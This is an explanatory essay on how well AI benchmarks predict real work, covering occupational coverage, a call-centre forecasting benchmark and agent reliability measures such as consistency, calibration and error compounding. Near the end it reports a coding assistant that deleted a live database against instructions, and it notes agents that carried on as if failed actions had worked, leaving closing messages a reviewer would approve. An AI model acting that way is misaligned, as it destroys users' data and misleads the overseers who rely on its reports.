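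Sun and colleagues argue that AI has had little economic impact so far largely because benchmarks haven't tested the right work, and that agents which pass their exam will be ready for industry to adopt. The first claim may be partly right, since developers tend to work on what benchmarks measure. The second needs evidence from companies that adopt the agents. An agent can deliver a perfect file but save no time if a colleague has to check every line. METR found a gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers, and it suspects that realistic tests such as GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval, have a similar gap.

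### How few occupations the tests cover

GDPval covers only 44 of the 867 occupations in the US government's 2018 classification. They come from important sectors, so they make up a larger share of the economy than of the list of occupations. But each occupation has only 30 tasks on average, and only five in the public set. The APEX benchmark covers just four kinds of work (investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary care), with 100 cases each, according to *DAYJOB*.

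Sun and colleagues sorted non-physical work into 55 fields and found that 16 earlier benchmarks together had no tasks in 13 of them. Their own collection has at least one task in every field, but some areas have very few. Of the 122 tasks in the current public version, 110 are in seven broad groups, such as business, computing and health. Law has two tasks, education and information have two combined, and the social sciences have one.

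Results on two tasks are almost no evidence of how well an agent can do a profession's work. An agent that can do half of all legal tasks has a one-in-four chance of completing both, and the same chance of completing neither. One of the sample tasks is to calculate legal fees from a billing register, which is also very different from arguing a case. These benchmarks cover only work at a computer, so they show little about the main part of a nurse's, electrician's or cook's job.

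We don't know whether a test made for one occupation predicts results on the job better than a general benchmark does. Rankings differ somewhat by field. Among Snorkel AI's other benchmarks, Gemini 4 Argon leads in legal work with 46.0%, Muse Wonder in manufacturing decisions with 27.8% and Grok 4.6 in finance with 25.1%. But in insurance underwriting, only half a point separates the top three models, so their order may be due to chance. General benchmarks may also provide much of the same information, since Zhu could predict scores on GDPval and similar tests fairly well from a plain average of other benchmarks. But that average included some work-related benchmarks, and GDPval is itself a test, so its scores may not match results on the job.

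### A ranking that carried over to real companies

The most encouraging evidence comes from Siddiqui and Perera, whose benchmark has language models manage simulated bank call centres. The researchers built the simulator from historical call records and tested it on later months at the same bank and on records from a second bank. Each model reads management reports and chooses a plan, such as moving staff to the evening shift. It then predicts how a fixed list of changes would affect outcomes like waiting times.

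Each prediction includes a range that the model expects to contain the true effect 80% of the time. The score for a range is

width of the range + 10 × the distance by which it misses the true effect

and lower is better. Suppose a model predicts that a change will cut waiting time by two to six minutes. If the true reduction is five minutes, the score is 4. If it is seven minutes, the score is 4 + 10 × 1 = 14. A model does well by giving narrow ranges that seldom miss.

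Siddiqui and Perera then asked the models to predict the effects of 33 changes that real organisations had made, such as software teams adopting AI coding assistants and changes at government call centres. They disguised the cases and excluded those where a model already seemed to know the outcome. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on the real changes as on the simulated ones, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

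The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, so the true agreement could be only moderate. The interval accounts for sampling variation in the real changes, but not for uncertainty in the simulated scores. Leaving out the two changes at one US bank lowered the correlation to 0.73. Several models in the middle of the ranking had almost equal scores on the real changes, so their order on those changes means little. The researchers fixed the main criteria before the benchmark runs, but settled on the final set of 33 changes only after they had the benchmark results.

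Despite these reservations, other benchmarks usually lack this kind of evidence, which covers many models and compares their predictions with actual events. Ranking models by benchmark score identified the better forecaster in 89% of pairs, compared with 67% for ranking by price and 60% for ranking by LMArena votes. The comparison with votes was not part of the original plan, and it leaves out one model.

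The real-world result covers only how accurately the models predicted the effects of changes that other people had chosen. No company carried out a model's plan. Even in the simulation, models that forecast well didn't always plan well. GPT-6 Luna forecast about as well as Claude Haiku 5.5, but its plans added almost no value and did worse than doing nothing in 43% of its runs.

The benchmark and the real test were also very similar. Both tested predictions about organisational changes and scored them in much the same way, so a model that estimated its own uncertainty well had an advantage on both. The share of a model's ranges that contained the true effect was strongly correlated between the two (0.78). A science quiz such as GPQA Diamond might be a much weaker predictor of the same outcome.

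Siddiqui works for Afterflow, which publishes the benchmark. Outsiders can't fully repeat the study because the simulator and the materials for the real cases are private. Siddiqui and Perera acknowledge that researchers would have to try the models' plans in working call centres to find out whether the highest-ranked models give the most valuable advice.

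## Whether a high average score means a reliable system

A company that lets an AI agent handle refunds needs to know not just the agent's average success rate, but also whether it will consistently get the same kind of request right and which requests a person should handle instead. Capability means that a system can do a task, while reliability means that it does the task each time, despite ordinary variation such as a reworded request, and within limits that its users know.

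### Two systems with the same average

Suppose that systems A and B each try 100 tasks eight times. System A solves the same 80 tasks on every attempt and never solves the other 20. System B has an independent 80% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Both average 80%, but A solves 80% of the tasks in all eight attempts, while B solves only about 17% of them in all eight (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168).

A's users can find out which 20 tasks it fails and give those to someone else, but this doesn't work for B because any task may go wrong next time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes such systems by sorting tasks into those an agent solves on every attempt, on some attempts and on none. A has no tasks in the middle group, and B has about 83.

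Researchers use two measures to tell these cases apart. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* succeed, and it comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents. If a system solves a task in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimates for that task are

at least one of *k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

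all *k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts from *n*. With four successes in five attempts, for example, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so the chance of succeeding twice is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the other measure is 100%. Researchers then average each measure over all the tasks.

*τ-bench* describes the first measure as suitable for programming, where automated tests can identify a successful attempt. In customer service, nobody picks the best of eight conversations, so the paper proposes the second measure.

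### Results from repeated trials

In *τ-bench*, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to follow company policy and leave the right records in a database. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result in which GPT-4o averaged 61% on the retail tasks but solved only 25% of them in all eight attempts. A system like A would have solved 61% of the tasks in all eight attempts, and a system like B about 2%, so GPT-4o was between the two.

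*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added 97 banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 documents and make an average of 9.5 tool calls per task. At the launch in March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the best average score, 25.5%, and no set-up solved more than 13.4% of the tasks in all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later raised the best average to 37.4%, according to *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the tests.

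*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if it left the records in the right state, with nothing missing and no unwanted changes.

| Model | Source | Attempts per task | Average success (%) | Success in all attempts (%) | Same average, but every task equally uncertain (%) |
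|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *Beyond pass@1* | 8 | 61 | 25 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Sierra | 4 | 25.5 | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Sierra | 4 | 37.4 | 20.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Li and colleagues | 20 | 66.5 | 47.5 | less than 0.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | Li and colleagues | 20 | 57.4 | 17.6 | less than 0.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Li and colleagues | 20 | 51.7 | 10.9 | less than 0.1 |

The last column gives the result for a system like B. All the models did much better than that, so each has many tasks it nearly always solves, but the number varies widely between models. Claude Opus 5 averaged only nine points higher than Kimi-K3 but solved almost three times as many tasks on every attempt. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% on every attempt, so it solved the remaining 78% on some attempts and failed them on others.

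On the banking tasks, the rate of success in all four attempts more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, while the average rose by less than half. Reliability can therefore improve faster than the average, although Sierra also changed how agents search the documents, which may explain some of the gain. Newer models have higher averages, and Qwen3.8 Max ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, but a system like A or one like B could get that score.

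Faults in a test can distort these measures too. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, found two while making a Japanese version of *τ-bench*. Some tasks didn't say which of a customer's payment cards to use, so the agent had to guess, and even a perfectly steady agent would look erratic. The scoring program also retried attempts that ended in an empty or malformed reply, and left them out of the average if the problem persisted. Under that rule, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks. It scored 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted these attempts as failures, as a customer would.

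An agent that does nothing can also look reliable. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a finding that agents that took no action passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. They would presumably pass the same tasks every time.

### Errors over many steps

One mistake can ruin a long task, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If a system gets each of *n* necessary steps right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. A system that is 99% reliable per step would complete a hundred-step task about 37% of the time.

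An error in any one component of a financial model can spread through the entire output, according to *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test built on five common types of these models. If an analyst enters last year's debt incorrectly, the interest, the profit and the valuation that depend on it will all be wrong.

The calculation assumes that the system never notices a mistake. Suppose instead that it makes an error with probability *e* at each step and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any harm. The chance of completing the task becomes

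(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps with a 1% error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Self-correction can therefore matter more than a modest improvement in accuracy. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. But a system that rechecks its work can also spoil steps it got right. If it repairs 90% of its errors and spoils no correct steps, it has a 90% chance of completing the task. If it also spoils one correct step in a thousand, that chance falls to 82%.

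Compounding a model's error rate on short questions over a long job therefore doesn't show that the job is impossible, but nor is it safe to assume that the model will catch its errors. Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts by what had visibly gone wrong. On average, in 80% of them the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. For Claude Opus 5 the share was 96%. These labels describe what happened but don't establish its cause, and a model with few failures of other kinds will have a high share of this one.

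### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether reliability has risen as fast as accuracy. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy it keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
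- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules such as verifying a customer's identity, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

The researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of *τ-bench*, cut to 26 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each model tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

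They measure the consistency of results by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the model's success rate on each task. System A scores 1, because *p* is always 1 or 0. System B scores 0.36 over a very large number of attempts, but its expected score is about 0.49 with only five attempts per task, which are too few to show the full variation. GPT-5.5 averaged 79.5% on the airline tasks, almost the same as the two imaginary systems. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page from the university's leaderboard for agents, lists the model's consistency of results as 0.83, so it was closer to A than to B.

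Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score, which rose much more slowly than accuracy over the 24 months. The gains were moderate on *τ-bench* and barely visible on GAIA, where agents can fail in more ways. Princeton HAL's *Agent* gives GPT-5.5 an overall reliability of 0.89 on *τ-bench*'s airline tasks and 0.79 on GAIA.

The way the score works may explain part of the slow rise. A model that fails every task every time gets full marks for consistency of results, so weak older models can score high, and scores can fall as newer models begin to solve some tasks. This may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. Most models also handled tool failures and changed formats so well that they had little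 room to improve. The finding that accuracy gains don't automatically bring reliability is sound, but the size of the gap depends on how reliability is measured.

Agents recovered well in the Princeton study, perhaps because the faults were artificial and often temporary, so trying again could be enough. In the business tasks, where Li and colleagues found failures, a tool might reject a request because the agent had skipped an earlier step, and the agent then had to work out what it had done wrong. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the faults they introduced represent only some of those that agents meet in practice. Rewording caused more trouble than the faults did, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question could lead the agent to a different search.

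They report safety separately because an average can hide a rare but severe failure. Someone who saw only GPT-5.5's safety score of 0.96 on the airline tasks might not guess that it broke a rule in about 6% of cases, or that those violations had an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high.

Only an average score close to 100% guarantees that a system is consistent, so reliability needs a separate measure at lower scores. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. If a system averages *a* and its attempts are independent, the share of tasks it solves in all *k* attempts must be between *a*ᵏ and *a*. For eight attempts, that range is 92% to 99% when the average is 99%, but 17% to 80% when the average is 80%.

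In Yano and colleagues' results, Claude Fable 5 averaged 99.4% over three attempts at each telephone-support task. Even if every failure was on a different task, it must have solved about 98% of the tasks all three times. It averaged 84.5% on the retail tasks, so it could have solved anywhere from 54% to 84% of them all three times.

### Stated confidence and actual success

An inconsistent agent is easier to work with if its stated confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its success rate. A well-calibrated model succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. To measure calibration, researchers group tasks by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and success rate, weighting each group by its size. If a model assigns 90% confidence to every task and succeeds on 55%, the gap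 is 35 percentage points.

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Older models were often overconfident, while the ratings from newer ones, particularly Claude models, were much closer to their actual success rates. GPT-5.5 had a calibration score of 0.89 on the airline tasks, which means its confidence and its success rate differed by an average of 11 points.

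A model's confidence helps users decide which results to check only if it tends to be higher on successes than on failures, a property called discrimination. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users find the fifth of its results that are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing successes with failures and calculating the share of pairs in which confidence was higher for the success. Random confidence scores would give 0.5, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. Discrimination has generally improved in newer models on *τ-bench* but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

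System A could in principle distinguish its successes from its failures perfectly by learning which tasks it always fails. System B can't predict which attempts will fail, so it would have to detect signs of trouble during the work. The Princeton study recorded confidence only at the end. A rating at that point can help someone decide whether to check a finished report, but it comes too late to stop an agent from sending a payment.

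### Weak subjects behind an average

Even a system that gives the same answers every time may be much worse at some subjects than its average suggests. Suppose 70% of a science test is biology. One model gets 95% of the biology questions right and 40% of the rest, for a total of 78.5%. Another gets 75% of both. The first model scores higher, but a chemist would be much better off with the second.

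Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, looked for this problem in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They found, for instance, that questions on biological concepts dominate ARC-Easy, a school science test, and outweigh physics, chemistry and geography. They measure evenness with an index they call Harmony:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln *m*, with *p*ᵢ proportional to *w*ᵢ × exp(−((*a*ᵢ − *μ*)/*b*)²)

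Here *m* is the number of groups of questions, *w*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of the test, *a*ᵢ is the model's accuracy on that group, *μ* is the model's overall accuracy, and *b* sets how quickly a group loses weight as its accuracy moves away from *μ*. The *p*ᵢ add up to 1. *H* is 1 when the groups are the same size and the model is equally accurate on all of them, and it falls as the sizes or accuracies become less even.

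The index combines uneven accuracy and uneven group sizes, which a reader might want to consider separately. If a model is equally accurate on two groups containing 70% and 30% of the questions, its *H* is 0.88, even though its average score matches its accuracy on both. The groups are also based on similarities in how a model answers, so they may not match the subjects a user cares about. A table of accuracy by subject is often more useful.

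When Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed very similar questions, scores changed significantly on the less even benchmarks but stayed about the same on the more even ones. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since they removed up to half of the questions from the least even benchmarks and as few as 5% from the most even. Evenness fell with model size in the Qwen and Llama families but rose in Gemma and OLMo.

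On the business tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 32%, but it succeeded on 69% of retail attempts and 8% of car insurance attempts. A shop relying on the average would have expected too little of it, and an insurer too much. Claude Opus 5 was much more even, with 81% in retail and 66% in car insurance, though it managed only 50% on hotel and travel bookings.

### Human error, checking and retrying

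People are unreliable too. The software maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. Organisations still get dependable work from fallible people through checks such as second signatures, and it would be unfair to demand perfection only from machines. An agent that fails one time in ten may be an improvement if staff fail more often and their mistakes are just as serious.

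Checking and retrying can greatly improve the results of an inconsistent system. If someone can always recognise a right answer, allowing up to three attempts raises system B's success rate to 99.2%, while system A's stays at 80% because it repeats its failures. System B is therefore the better choice when the check is perfect and takes little effort. Taking the most common of several answers also helps B without a separate check, at least when the answers can be compared and counted. With five attempts, the majority answer would be right 94% of the time for B and still 80% for A.

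Real systems fall between the two. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis in several stages, reports the results of three attempts at each task. In one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 26 and every time on 15, so retrying could help on up to 11 tasks. In another group of 18 tasks, labelled "divert", it failed every attempt.

The reliability of the accepted work then depends on the check. Suppose B retries until a reviewer accepts its work, and the reviewer accepts all the correct results and a quarter of the wrong ones. Then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25), or 94%, of the accepted results will be right, and further retries can't raise that percentage. Code with good tests and mathematical proofs that a computer can verify are easy to check, but a set of accounts may not be. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts had ended normally after valid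 changes to the records, so a reviewer who saw only the agent's closing message would often have approved them.

For a second attempt to help, mistakes also have to be reversible. A programmer can review code and discard bad code before anyone uses it, and Rabanser and colleagues think this review explains why coding assistants spread so widely despite their faults. An agent that acts on its own doesn't have this protection. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A second attempt can't restore the data unless someone has kept a backup.

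A tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer because of one wrong answer from its chatbot. The chatbot told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. He bought a full-price ticket for a family funeral, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that he should have checked the information elsewhere, but the tribunal disagreed.
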